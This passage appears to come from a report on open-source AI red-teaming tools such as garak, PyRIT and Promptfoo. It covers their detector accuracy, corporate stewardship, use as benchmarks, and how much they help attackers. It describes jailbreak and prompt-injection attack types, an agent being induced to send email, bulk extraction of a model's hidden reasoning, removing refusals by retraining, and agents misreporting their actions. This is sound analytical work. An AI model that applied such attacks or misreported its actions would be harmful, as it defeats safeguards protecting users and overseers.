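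Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether garak's detectors or Grok was right. In the 22 disputed categories, garak's detectors matched GPT-5.2's verdicts on 72% of replies and Grok matched them on 89%. The two language models may share blind spots, which would inflate Grok's figure. As a check, the paper's first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. That is reassuring, but it is the judgement of one person, who had helped to design the test.

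Agreement averaged 72% but varied widely between categories. garak's detectors agreed with the referee every time when the probe checked whether a model would reproduce test strings that antivirus and spam filters recognise. They agreed 21% of the time on requests to write malware and 2% of the time on misleading claims. A detector that disagrees with the referee 98% of the time is probably measuring something different from what the referee was asked to judge. If so, the developers need to decide what counts as success before they can improve the detector.

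Simple detectors were better than Grok in four categories, including tests of whether a model repeats its training data, where searching for exact words makes sense. They are almost free to run, while using Grok for every category added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost about $15. Erez and colleagues got most of the benefit by replacing only the worst detectors with Grok. The first few replacements added 15 cents and raised agreement with the referee to about 82%. The best combination, with 17 detectors replaced, reached almost 90%.

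These results apply to version 0.13.2 of garak, in which 82% of the detectors followed fixed rules. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, but adding probes doesn't make the success rates more accurate unless the detectors also improve.

Both tools can also test AI agents. garak has probes for agents, images and sound. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* judges PyRIT effective for testing how the language models inside agents respond to manipulation. An agent also has ordinary software around the model, and flaws in its access controls or in how it runs code call for a conventional penetration test.

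Attacks on agents can be easier to judge than attacks on chatbots, because a tester may be able to see what the agent did. When OpenAI's test system got the Atlas browser agent to send a resignation letter, the letter was in the user's sent mail, so no language model had to judge whether a reply was harmful. That evidence is almost as clear as a Metasploit session. A tester who sees only the conversation may not have such clear evidence, since an agent can report doing something it hasn't done.

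## Why AI companies maintain tools that attack AI models

NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI make language models, and each controls a free tool for attacking such models. Most of Metasploit's modules, by contrast, attack software that its owner, Rapid7, does not make. An AI company has sound business reasons to maintain an attack tool, but it may have to decide whether to publish a test that its own model fails.

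### Who controls each tool

Leon Derczynski began garak as a personal project. According to Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source software, garak's code repository dates from 10 May 2023 and was originally under Derczynski's own GitHub account. By the end of 2024 it had moved to NVIDIA's account, although the copyright notice in NVIDIA's introduction to the tool still named Derczynski.

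Leon Derczynski is now a principal research scientist at NVIDIA and a professor in Copenhagen. According to his NVIDIA page, he leads garak with the team behind NeMo Guardrails, software that filters a language model's input and output. He and his colleagues write on garak's website that NVIDIA backs the tool and will continue to do so.

PyRIT has belonged to Microsoft since the company's AI red team wrote the earliest code in 2022, as one-off scripts for testing generative models. Microsoft had released another attack tool, Counterfit, in 2021, but that was for older kinds of machine learning. The red team added features to its scripts as it tested new products, and Microsoft published the result in 2024. Munoz and Minnich (2024), two of the developers, describe PyRIT as independent of any particular model or platform, so people can use it to test competitors' models as well as Microsoft's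 own.

Ian Webster wrote Promptfoo on nights and weekends while leading a language-model team at the chat company Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. He and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it in 2024, and OpenAI bought the company in 2026. Meta publishes CyberSecEval in Purple Llama, its collection of security tools for language models.

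Two other tools are maintained by organisations that don't sell AI models. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 but has since given it to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI. In Petri, one model audits the target by putting it through simulated situations, and another checks the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Since May 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published Inspect, a general toolkit for running and scoring tests of AI models.

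| Tool | Started by | Steward in late 2026 | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Leon Derczynski | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Microsoft | MIT |
| Promptfoo | Ian Webster | OpenAI | MIT |
| Petri | Anthropic | Meridian Labs | MIT |
| Inspect | AISI | AISI | MIT |

The Rundown AI is the source for Petri's licence, and Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) is the source for the other four. Like Metasploit's BSD licence, both of the licences these tools use allow a company to build a closed product on the code. Derczynski and colleagues say many companies have built successful products on garak. NVIDIA can tolerate this more easily than Moore could, because it earns its money from chips.

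Garak's contributor counts overstate how many people write most of its code. By May 2025, 28 people had made 1,287 commits (recorded changes), but one person had made about 74% of them. The project has since grown to 99 contributors, according to Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* (2026), and the developers accepted 45 proposed changes between mid-September and mid-November 2026.

Work on PyRIT was more evenly spread. In 2025, 75 people made 608 commits to Microsoft's repository, and the most active contributor made 27% of them. However, five people Microsoft credited at PyRIT's launch together appear to have made 64% of the commits. PyRIT had 117 contributors by February 2026.

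Public funding did not spread the work much further. AISI reports more than 240 contributors to Inspect, but in 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, two accounts in the name of its creator, JJ Allaire, had submitted 41% of the proposed changes (655 of 1,613).

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo. It planned to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for businesses that create and run AI agents. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) puts Promptfoo's most recent valuation at $119 million, after a funding round the year before, but OpenAI may have paid much more or less. By April, Promptfoo's project page described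 the tool as "now part of OpenAI".

OpenAI gained a large user base with Promptfoo. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 used it each month. TechInformed pointed out that Promptfoo's value before the deal extended beyond OpenAI's models. OpenAI now controls a tool that developers use to compare its models with those of Anthropic and other competitors. The project page names Anthropic as a user.

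Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep Promptfoo open source and to keep supporting many companies' models. Outsiders can check both promises, as they could with Rapid7's promises about Metasploit. Eight months later, Promptfoo still had its MIT licence, and its developers had released a new version on 25 October. But Webster and D'Angelo did not promise to look as hard for faults in OpenAI's models as in its rivals', a promise that would be much harder to check.

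### What the companies gain

AI companies need to test their own products. Microsoft developed PyRIT from its experience testing its chatbots Bing Chat and Copilot. NVIDIA has two red teams that check its models and infrastructure. If a model falls short, NVIDIA postpones its release until developers have improved it. When someone finds an exploit in one model, NVIDIA can store it in garak and try it on others, so testers don't have to rediscover it. Publishing the tools also lets volunteers contribute probes and converters that the companies would otherwise have to write themselves.

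Microsoft and NVIDIA also sell products that use the free tools. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, a service for its cloud customers, uses PyRIT to run attacks. Microsoft bills customers for the evaluations that determine whether each attack succeeded (Microsoft, 2025). In November 2025, it extended the service to test AI agents as well as models.

NVIDIA packages garak as NeMo Auditor. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Scanning* describes NeMo Auditor as an early-access product, and NVIDIA's *NeMo Auditor* lists a paid enterprise licence as a requirement for production use. NVIDIA also recommends garak to developers who want to see how well NeMo Guardrails works. A developer might scan an unprotected model, find that a third of the attacks succeed, add the guardrails and scan again. Although garak is free, scanning this way helps NVIDIA sell the guardrails.

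This is close to Rapid7's open-core business, but NVIDIA and Microsoft can afford to lose money on the tool if it brings customers to their chips or cloud services. OpenAI may want to make security a separate business. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits. Agent Security Index lists Zscaler's purchase of the red-teaming company SPLX, announced in November 2025, and CrowdStrike's agreement a year later to buy Dreadnode. Both buyers are established companies that mainly sell security, so their position is closer to Rapid7's.

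A public tool could also help with recruiting. People who contribute good probes have shown that they can do the work, and a company that buys a tool may also get its developers. Promptfoo had 23 people when OpenAI agreed to buy it. NVIDIA says its red-teaming builds a pool of highly skilled people. But the companies don't give recruiting as a reason for maintaining the tools in their announcements, so it may be only a side effect.

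Stewards also influence what testers count as a failure. NVIDIA has published its own definition of red-teaming, and Derczynski belongs to the core team behind OWASP's list of the main risks in language-model applications. In a small field, the same people will often write both the definitions and the tools, and their expertise is a good reason to involve them. Still, a scan can only report failures that its probes look for, and many users never change a tool's default settings.

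The choice of judge, which scores the model's replies, matters as much as the choice of probes. PyRIT lets users score replies with the content filters from Microsoft's cloud. If a company uses the same filter to protect its chatbot and to score the tests, any kind of harmful reply the filter misses will reach users, and the test will record no failure. This can happen without anyone at Microsoft intending it. A tester can avoid the problem by using a judge from another company or reading a sample of the replies.

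Finally, the tools produce records that a company can show to auditors and regulators. OpenAI promotes Promptfoo's reports as a way to meet "growing governance, risk, and compliance expectations". NVIDIA includes its red-team findings in the documentation for its models. Such reports show that someone ran tests, but a regulator would need to know who chose the probes and how often the detectors are wrong before treating a low failure rate as evidence of safety.

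### When the steward's own model is under test

Leaving out one family of attacks can change which model looks safer. Suppose a company maintains a scanner that averages attack success rates over ten families. Against the company's own model, 5% of attacks succeed in nine families and 80% in the tenth, for an average of 12.5%. Against a rival's model, 10% succeed in every family. If the company leaves out the tenth family, its own model's average falls to 5% while the rival's stays at 10%. Both published averages are accurate, but a customer relying on them would choose the model with the serious weakness.

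Delays are harder to judge because there is often a good reason for them, such as coordinated disclosure, which NVIDIA recommends for language models too. With BlueKeep, different organisations reported the flaw, patched it and published the Metasploit module. If OpenAI's staff find a jailbreak in an OpenAI model, OpenAI makes all of these decisions. It could fix its own model and then publish the probe while its rivals were still vulnerable. An outsider would see only the date the probe appeared.

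A company that maintains an attack tool may also want to spare its customers and partners from bad results. NVIDIA sells chips to many of the companies whose models garak attacks, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. But a company that sells guardrails benefits when a scan of an unprotected model looks alarming. These interests could therefore bias a scanner toward either understating or exaggerating failures.

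None of the stewards' announcements describes a probe that the company withheld to protect its own model, but a company would be unlikely to announce that. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI openly keeps GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, in-house, saying it is too dangerous to release. That may be the right decision, but it means OpenAI can run attacks on its models that Promptfoo's users can't.

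The scanner comparison by Brokman and colleagues offers limited evidence on whether a company's tool favours its own models. Meta's CyberSecEval ranked Meta's Llama 3 as the hardest of the four models to jailbreak, but so did garak and PyRIT, and garak gave it a much larger lead. Meta's tool therefore showed no obvious bias towards Meta's model, though the comparison covered only one small Meta model and the scanners were often wrong.

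Researchers could learn more from the tools' repositories by listing jailbreaks that became public, noting which companies' models were vulnerable, and measuring how long each tool took to add a probe. If a steward was consistently slower when its own models were vulnerable, that would be good evidence of bias. Researchers could also read the contributions that a steward rejected. By mid-2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA / garak issue stats*, garak's developers had accepted 133 of 176 proposed changes. The other 43 may include changes that were still awaiting a decision or had ordinary programming faults, so someone would have to read them individually. Even this would miss a probe that the steward's own staff found and never submitted.

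### Forks, outside contributors and rival tools

The open licences give users some protection. A tester who knows of a jailbreak that garak lacks can add it to a private copy in an afternoon, without NVIDIA's permission. That is much easier than taking over a whole scanner, as OpenVAS's developers did.

A lasting fork of garak or PyRIT would take more work. One person was still responsible for almost three quarters of garak's changes in 2025, and a fork would have to replace that person's knowledge. Trademarks are another obstacle, as with Metasploit, because Microsoft's terms forbid modified versions of PyRIT from implying that Microsoft sponsors them. A fork also can't supply attacks that only the steward knows about.

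Outsiders can also contribute probes to the official versions, and many do, but the steward decides which to accept and which probes run by default. For a customer who only runs the standard scan, these decisions matter more than the right to copy the code.

Supporters can also argue that the companies need their tools to work. If Microsoft weakened PyRIT, its own red team would miss problems in Copilot that customers or criminals might find later. This is a good reason to doubt that a company would sabotage its main testing tool. The argument is weaker for the public version, because a company can keep its best probes to itself, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

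Competition probably protects users better than any of this. NVIDIA has little reason to hide a weakness in a rival's model, and both worked examples in its late-2024 introduction to garak targeted OpenAI models. A jailbreak that OpenAI left out of Promptfoo could still turn up in garak or PyRIT. A customer choosing between models can run two or three tools from different maintainers and investigate where their results differ. Competition helps less with a failure that every developer's models share, since no company gains an advantage by drawing attention to it.

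### Giving the tests to someone else

Anthropic's position with Petri was especially awkward because it wrote the scenarios, ran the tests and made some of the models that people might compare. It had used the tool to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared results for recent models.

Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that others in the industry would see its results as "neutral and credible". That amounts to admitting that people might reasonably doubt a test run by a company whose own model is being tested, even if the company has done nothing wrong. NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI have kept their own tools.

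Anthropic still supports and uses Petri after the handover, according to The Rundown AI. As any developer can with a public test, Anthropic can run Petri before releasing a model and train the model to do better in Petri's scenarios. But it no longer decides which scenarios go into the next version.

AISI has no model to sell, so it avoids the conflict more completely. It says it publishes Inspect and its other testing software to make evaluation easier for people who would otherwise have to build everything themselves. Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. As a government institute, though, AISI may have other interests, such as staying on good terms with the companies that give it early access to their models.

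Inspect and Petri also depend on some of the same people. Allaire, who created Inspect, is a founder at Meridian Labs, and PyPI's *JJ Allaire* lists Inspect and two of Petri's add-ons under one account. This overlap is probably good for the software, since the tools work well together, but a customer who runs both does not get two fully independent assessments.

OpenAI has kept Promptfoo but is letting outsiders run their own tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of results. Outside testing addresses omitted probes more directly than giving Promptfoo a new steward would, because an outside group can write a test that OpenAI had no part in choosing. But the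 program covers only OpenAI's systems, so a business comparing several companies' models still has to rely mostly on the public tools.

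## How far garak and PyRIT have become standard

garak and PyRIT are among the best-known tools for testing language models, and other companies have begun to build on them. garak's developers write on its website that independent articles constantly recommend it "as industry standard". Much of the evidence for this comes from the tools' owners or from companies with a related product to sell. Few people outside those companies treat either tool as a test that a model must pass, and garak's own developers have argued against using it that way.

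### Use by the owners

NVIDIA tests its own models with garak. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes garak as "a highest-priority assessment of models before release". Derczynski, who created garak, is one of the paper's four authors. NVIDIA also includes garak in the safety procedure it recommends to businesses that adopt open models, and its software catalogue offers a version packaged for NeMo Evaluator, NVIDIA's system for running model tests.

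Microsoft's red team relies heavily on PyRIT. The company's AI Red Teaming Agent, which runs PyRIT for cloud customers, is still in preview, and Microsoft advises against using it for production work. OpenAI directs developers to Promptfoo and offers large customers a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming. Each company steers its customers towards the tool it owns, which makes it harder for any one tool to become the standard.

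### Use by everyone else

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, is the clearest example of another company adopting garak. It built a testing system on garak and included it in Red Hat AI 3.4 as a technology preview, an unfinished feature for customers to try. According to an entry in Red Hat's issue tracker, the company wanted its own package of garak because customers in regulated industries need copies from a supplier they trust, and some of their systems have no internet connection.

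The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, chose PyRIT for its 2026 study of agent testing partly because Microsoft and other model developers use it extensively. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* lists PyRIT, garak, Promptfoo and CyberSecEval as the most widely adopted automated frameworks. Dreadnode, the company behind that paper, sells a competing product and so had little reason to exaggerate the popularity of these frameworks.

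Developers can also get a demanding test without garak or PyRIT by hiring outside testers who have their own tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan, a security company, tested a new model before its release. Gray Swan used Shade, an attacking agent trained partly on techniques from the company's public hacking contests. Shade could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Depending on the scenario, the attempts were judged by a language model with a list of criteria or by a program that checked the state of the system afterwards. One report can't show how common this arrangement is.

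Training courses have adopted both tools. A Black Hat course sold through Informa Connect teaches garak and PyRIT, though one of its leaders, Amanda Minnich, helped develop PyRIT at Microsoft. O'Reilly's *AI Security and Red Teaming (Hacking with AI)*, taught by the security author Omar Santos, covers both, along with Meta's Purple Llama and several other tools.

Professional exams in attacking AI systems now exist too. OffSec's AI-300 course costs at least $1,749 and leads to a 24-hour practical exam. SANS groups the objectives of its GAIPT qualification by type of attack, such as direct and indirect input, and a candidate could meet objectives like these with many different tools.

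Official recognition is weaker. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has an entry for garak that repeats much of the wording of the developers' paper. A product directory also lists garak under OWASP's *LLM Vulnerability Scanner*. These entries help people find the tool, but they neither require its use nor define an acceptable result.

AppSec Santa, a software review site, reported 6,938 GitHub stars for garak in February 2026. *Red Teaming AI Systems*, an online course chapter, lists 3,556 stars and about 99,000 downloads a month for PyRIT at around the same time. These second-hand figures are a rough measure of popularity. A star is only a bookmark, and automated systems often download a package again each time they rebuild a program, so PyRIT could have far fewer than 99,000 users.

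### What a common test needs

If two penetration testers run the same Metasploit module against the same unpatched server, both should normally get a session. They can report the flaw under the same CVE number, and the server's owner can look up the patch.

Language-model testers have less basis for agreeing on a result. Because a model's replies vary, two testers might send the same prompt once each and reach opposite conclusions. Repeating the prompt helps, but it produces a success rate, and someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

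There is also no established system for identifying failures. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts reports of single incidents with supporting evidence and keeps separate entries for recurring failures. It uses a working definition of "AI vulnerability" because the field has not settled on one. garak can send its findings to AVID automatically, but many different prompts may expose the same weakness, and one fix may not stop them all.

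Derczynski and colleagues note that garak can group the same scan results by OWASP's list of risks, AVID's classification or another scheme, and that the failures cluster in different categories depending on the scheme. They advise users to choose one that suits the application.

PyRIT users may have even less in common. The Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT had no official, curated library of attack patterns, so its testers had to assemble their own prompts. Two companies could both truthfully say they had tested a chatbot with PyRIT without using any of the same prompts.

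### One reply, two policies

The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. Derczynski and colleagues write that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". They add that getting offensive text out of such a model may be "bad form" but isn't a security issue.

Suppose a tester is comparing a writing assistant for novelists with a bank's customer assistant. The tester asks each one five times for a scene in which a swindler phones a pensioner, pretends to work for his bank and talks him out of his savings. Both give the same replies, three convincing scenes and two refusals.

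A detector for fraudulent content would flag three of the five replies, so garak would report an attack success rate of 60% for both services. The novelists' service allows crime scenes, so its owner would see no security failure in them and would probably complain about the two refusals. The bank built its assistant to answer questions about accounts, so it would count all three replies as failures and might worry most about how well the assistant imitated the bank's staff.

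A tool that isn't given the services' policies can only report that each service wrote a fraud scene on three of five tries. A tester who knows the policies could give PyRIT a different scoring question for each service. For the bank, the question might be whether the reply does anything other than help with banking, which would also catch a love poem that a fraud detector would pass. For the novelists, it might be whether the scene contains details that would help a real swindler, which a person may have to judge.

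garak has begun to allow for such differences. In some scans, according to garak's documentation, it now labels each attempt with an intent and breaks down the results by intent as well as by attack technique. The owner of the fiction service could then disregard the intents its policy allows, though it would still have to write the policy.

Derczynski and colleagues' rule works better for some harms than for others. A love poem from a banking assistant is a problem only because of the bank's policy, but instructions for making a nerve agent would be dangerous from any model, even one whose owner had never written a policy. NVIDIA's own risk assessment lists help with chemical and biological weapons among the hazards that highly capable general-purpose models may present.

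### garak as a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed test that lets people compare models by their scores. Besides the problem of differing policies, Derczynski and colleagues object that a benchmark only suits people who already know which vulnerabilities they are looking for and how to trigger them. They designed garak for exploration, to show where a model is likely to fail. The garak *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, and says that scores from different probes can't meaningfully be compared.

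People compare models with garak anyway, including Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on garak. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) used it in *Weakest Link in the Chain* to test whether reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, are easier to attack than ordinary ones. They ran 35 probes, sampling each three times, on a pair of models from each of the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

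| Type of attack | Probes | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play as a character without rules | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Code that would run in a web browser | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Tree of Attacks | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |

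Across all 35 probes, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.5% on the ordinary ones, so Krishna and colleagues concluded that the reasoning models were slightly more robust on average. But almost half the probes were role-play jailbreaks. If each of the seven attack types counted equally, the reasoning models would be slightly less robust, at 45.1% against 44.4%. The right weighting depends on which attacks matter for the application.

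The results for single types of attack are more useful, and Krishna and colleagues emphasise them too, but they hide large differences between model families. Tree of Attacks succeeded on 3.7% of tries against DeepSeek's ordinary model and 81.5% against its reasoning model, while in the Llama family the reasoning model resisted it better. The percentages fit a sample of only 27 replies per model, but a change from one success to 22 is too large to be chance. The Llama comparison is less controlled, since Meta made the ordinary model and NVIDIA made the reasoning one, which is also smaller. NVIDIA owns garak, but the results did not favour it, as its model had the highest overall attack success rate of the three reasoning models, at 53.5%.

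garak's developers have since given users who want a single number a way to get one. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains the method. garak grades each result from 1 (awful) to 5 (great), once for the model's pass rate and once for how it compares with other models, and keeps the lower grade. It then takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of the two most important tiers of probes. This is the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and low grades pull it down more than they would an ordinary average. The final score counts the top tier twice:

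score = (2 × top-tier mean + second-tier mean) / 3

If a model gets 5, 5 and 2 in the top tier, the harmonic mean is 3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/2), or 3.3. With a second-tier mean of 4, the score is 3.6. Ordinary averages would have given 4.0 and made the weak result less noticeable.

The documentation says that relying on this score instead of the full report is a security risk, "without exceptions". Scores are comparable only between runs that use the same version and settings of garak, and a newer version will most likely give the same model a lower score. A buyer who requires a score of at least 4 therefore also has to specify the version, and the requirement will become easier to meet as that version ages.

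### Scans as a pass mark

Some products present a garak scan as closer to a certificate than garak's developers would like. TrustyAI, an open-source project linked to Red Hat, offers garak scans under the heading "Compliance", with OWASP's list and AVID's classification as "benchmarks". Both classify risks without setting a level of safety that a model could comply with. Red Hat advertises its own system as accessible to teams without deep security expertise in each component.

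Developers can also add a scan to their automated build and release process, so that a change goes ahead only if the model passes. The Cloud Security Alliance tried this with PyRIT, but it is unclear how many companies do it with either PyRIT or garak. The scan can catch a change that makes the model more vulnerable, but a company may take a pass to mean the chatbot is safe, as some buyers of penetration tests accepted a Nessus report instead.

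Microsoft's red team turned to automation when the company had too many AI products to test entirely by hand. PyRIT let the team cover more risks and find serious problems sooner, but the team's staff still decide which harms to look for and which attacks are worth pursuing. Language models can often recognise hate speech in a reply, but Microsoft has found them less reliable at judging replies on specialist subjects such as medicine or chemical weapons, where it needs experts.

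The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) similarly recommends recording an agent's actions separately and comparing them with what the agent wrote. If an agent writes that it will disable a firewall, PyRIT can score the sentence but can't detect whether the agent then disabled the firewall.

NVIDIA also uses people to attack its models, and Simkin and colleagues present garak partly as a way to decide where those people should focus. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rated companies' plans for managing severe risks, still gave NVIDIA 0% for open-ended red-teaming by third parties. The raters acknowledged that garak's volunteers help catalogue more examples of known types of attack, but the criterion required qualified outside experts who could discover kinds of risk nobody had considered.

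## Whether jailbreak libraries help attackers as much as exploit frameworks do

Criminals can download garak or PyRIT as easily as Metasploit, but they probably benefit much less from them. An exploit can give an attacker control of a machine, while a jailbreak usually produces text similar to what the attacker could often get some other way. The difference is smaller when the target is an AI agent that can read email, open files or use passwords. The evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have measured how much either kind of tool helps attackers.

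### What the makers say

garak's developers discussed misuse when they published the tool. Derczynski and colleagues warn that garak, like Metasploit, can affect systems in live use and that people need authorisation to run it. They accept that its release "may initially allow malicious users to more successfully target LLMs". But they expect a net gain in safety, because people will report the weaknesses they find and because published software exploits have prompted research into defences.

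Microsoft writes in its paper on PyRIT that the tool "lowers the barrier to entry" for attacks on AI models, so that security researchers can test their own models. In a disclaimer, Microsoft rejects malicious use and asks users to report flaws to whoever develops or hosts the model.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who work on Microsoft's red team, are blunter about the risk in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They compare powerful tools to a broom, which can sweep a floor or hit someone over the head. They write that PyRIT can get past a model's safeguards automatically when the attacking model is a strong one, such as GPT-4, without its usual restrictions. Criminals would be limited to uncensored models available to the public, so PyRIT is probably less effective for them than for Microsoft.

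The garak and PyRIT papers cite the same 2021 review of ways to disclose vulnerabilities as grounds for optimism. Such a review can support the advice to report flaws, but it is weaker support for publishing a program that anyone can run without reporting anything.

### Five parts of uplift

A tool may double an attacker's chance of success and still be of little use if the attack stops working the next day or gains the attacker little of value. The table compares jailbreak libraries with exploit frameworks on five factors, with chatbots and agents listed separately because the answers for them differ a good deal.

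| Factor (this report's analysis) | Exploit framework | Probe library against a hosted chatbot | Probe library against an agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over free alternatives | Large for a beginner, small for an expert | Small, since jailbreaks circulate freely and other models refuse less | Uncertain, since each agent may need its own attack |
| How long an attack works | Until each owner patches, often months | Until the operator changes the model or its filters | Longer, if the flaw is in the customer's own software |
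| Number of targets | Every unpatched machine | In effect one, the model | Every agent built in a similar way |
| Worth of a success | Control of a machine | Text, no better than the model can write | Whatever the agent can read or do |
| Chance of being caught | Low where nobody is watching | High for a bulk scan, but the penalty is often a lost account | Lower, since the traffic comes from the victim's account |

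### What attackers can get without a library

Metasploit's developers do work that few beginners could do themselves, but most jailbreaks are ordinary text that an attacker can copy from a forum. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than the character strings researchers find by mathematical search. They also say that jailbreaking most models takes little effort, which explains why real attackers seldom use more demanding methods. They wrote this in January 2025, and the best safeguards have improved since then.

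Much of the material in the libraries was already public. garak's developers turned published research into probes, and PyRIT's jailbreak templates came, with permission, from a website that collected them. The website has since closed, but PyRIT preserves its contents, which helps both attackers and testers a little.

Jailbreak libraries mainly add speed. A company needs that speed if it has many models to check, but an attacker who wants one answer may need only one working prompt.

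However, bulk testing can be worthwhile for a well-organised group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that wanted to train its own model on Claude's hidden reasoning. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal that reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. garak and PyRIT automate much the same procedure. Anthropic doesn't name the software the lab used, and a lab that can train language models can write its own program to send prompts.

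Some attackers don't need a jailbreak because they can download an open-weight model and retrain it to stop refusing. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's open Llama models to refuse certain subjects. One of the attacks they tested undid this with further training on ordinary questions and answers. An attacker with a retrained model doesn't need a special prompt for each request, so a probe library adds little.

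Attackers can also switch to a model that refuses less. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of the scientists wanted help with research that could make viruses more dangerous. The platform's developer built a mechanism to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic also watched Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, try to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, give up because of the safeguards, and move to two other models that Zhipu's staff thought were less well protected.

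Switching to a more permissive model is a disadvantage if that model is also less capable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6, at its longest reasoning setting, scored higher on every test than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker with a hard problem would therefore gain something by jailbreaking the stronger model. How much depends on how far the best hosted models are ahead of the permissive ones, which will change with each release.

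### How long a jailbreak lasts

A company that hosts a model can fix it for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Derczynski and colleagues borrow the phrase "fragile prompts" for attacks that fail after an update. A ten-month-old jailbreak may work only on models whose developers never dealt with it, while a Metasploit module for a ten-year-old flaw still works on any machine that nobody has updated.

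Nobody seems to have published how long a typical jailbreak keeps working after someone adds it to a library. A researcher could find out by running the same version of garak against the same commercial service every month. The result would matter to the makers' argument, since publishing a prompt that fails within a week probably does little harm.

Central control is less useful when a company keeps selling older models. Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Its filters blocked that kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which had fewer safeguards. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Its safeguards reduced how much help the researcher got but did not stop the misuse.

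Open-weight models are the extreme case, since a developer can't recall a copy from someone else's computer. A jailbreak that works on the copy will keep working until the copy's owner changes the model. Developers therefore have a strong reason to test before release, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models. Its red team spent six weeks preparing datasets and testing the models, using PyRIT to send more than a thousand prompts covering 15 kinds of harm. The team imitated both unskilled attackers, who just asked for harmful content, and intermediate ones, who used public jailbreaks, translations and simple encodings. Other staff retrained the models between rounds, and harmful replies fell in every category.

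A small developer without a red team could do some of this with the free version of PyRIT. That is a benefit of publishing the tool, even if a determined attacker can later retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

### Targets and victims

An attacker can reuse an exploit on each new machine. If a Metasploit module works on 30% of 1,000 exposed servers, the attacker gains control of 300, and each may hold something different worth stealing.

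If a jailbreak works 30% of the time, an attacker who tries it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. That first success gives the attacker most of what there is to gain, and another 990 attempts would produce more versions of the same answer. The attacker also gains nothing by jailbreaking other customers' chatbots if they all run the same model.

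Once someone publishes a jailbreak, thousands of people can use it to ask their own forbidden questions until the operator notices. A probe library could therefore do harm by supplying many attackers at once, even though each has only one target. This resembles the old worry about script kiddies, but the operator can respond to all of them with a single update.

### Who sees the attack

Many organisations have nobody who would notice an exploit. But prompts to a hosted model pass through the operator's computers, where a scan with thousands of hostile prompts is easy to spot. When garak's developers tried its attacking model on a system from the company Cohere, they could not get full results because Cohere's service rejected such toxic prompts.

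Being caught may not set the attacker back much, though. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the covert platform for life scientists, but the operator returned within days and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

Stolen accounts are a more serious problem for detection. For a month in 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties and media through stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. The hacktivist's traffic mixed with that of the keys' real owners, who paid for it.

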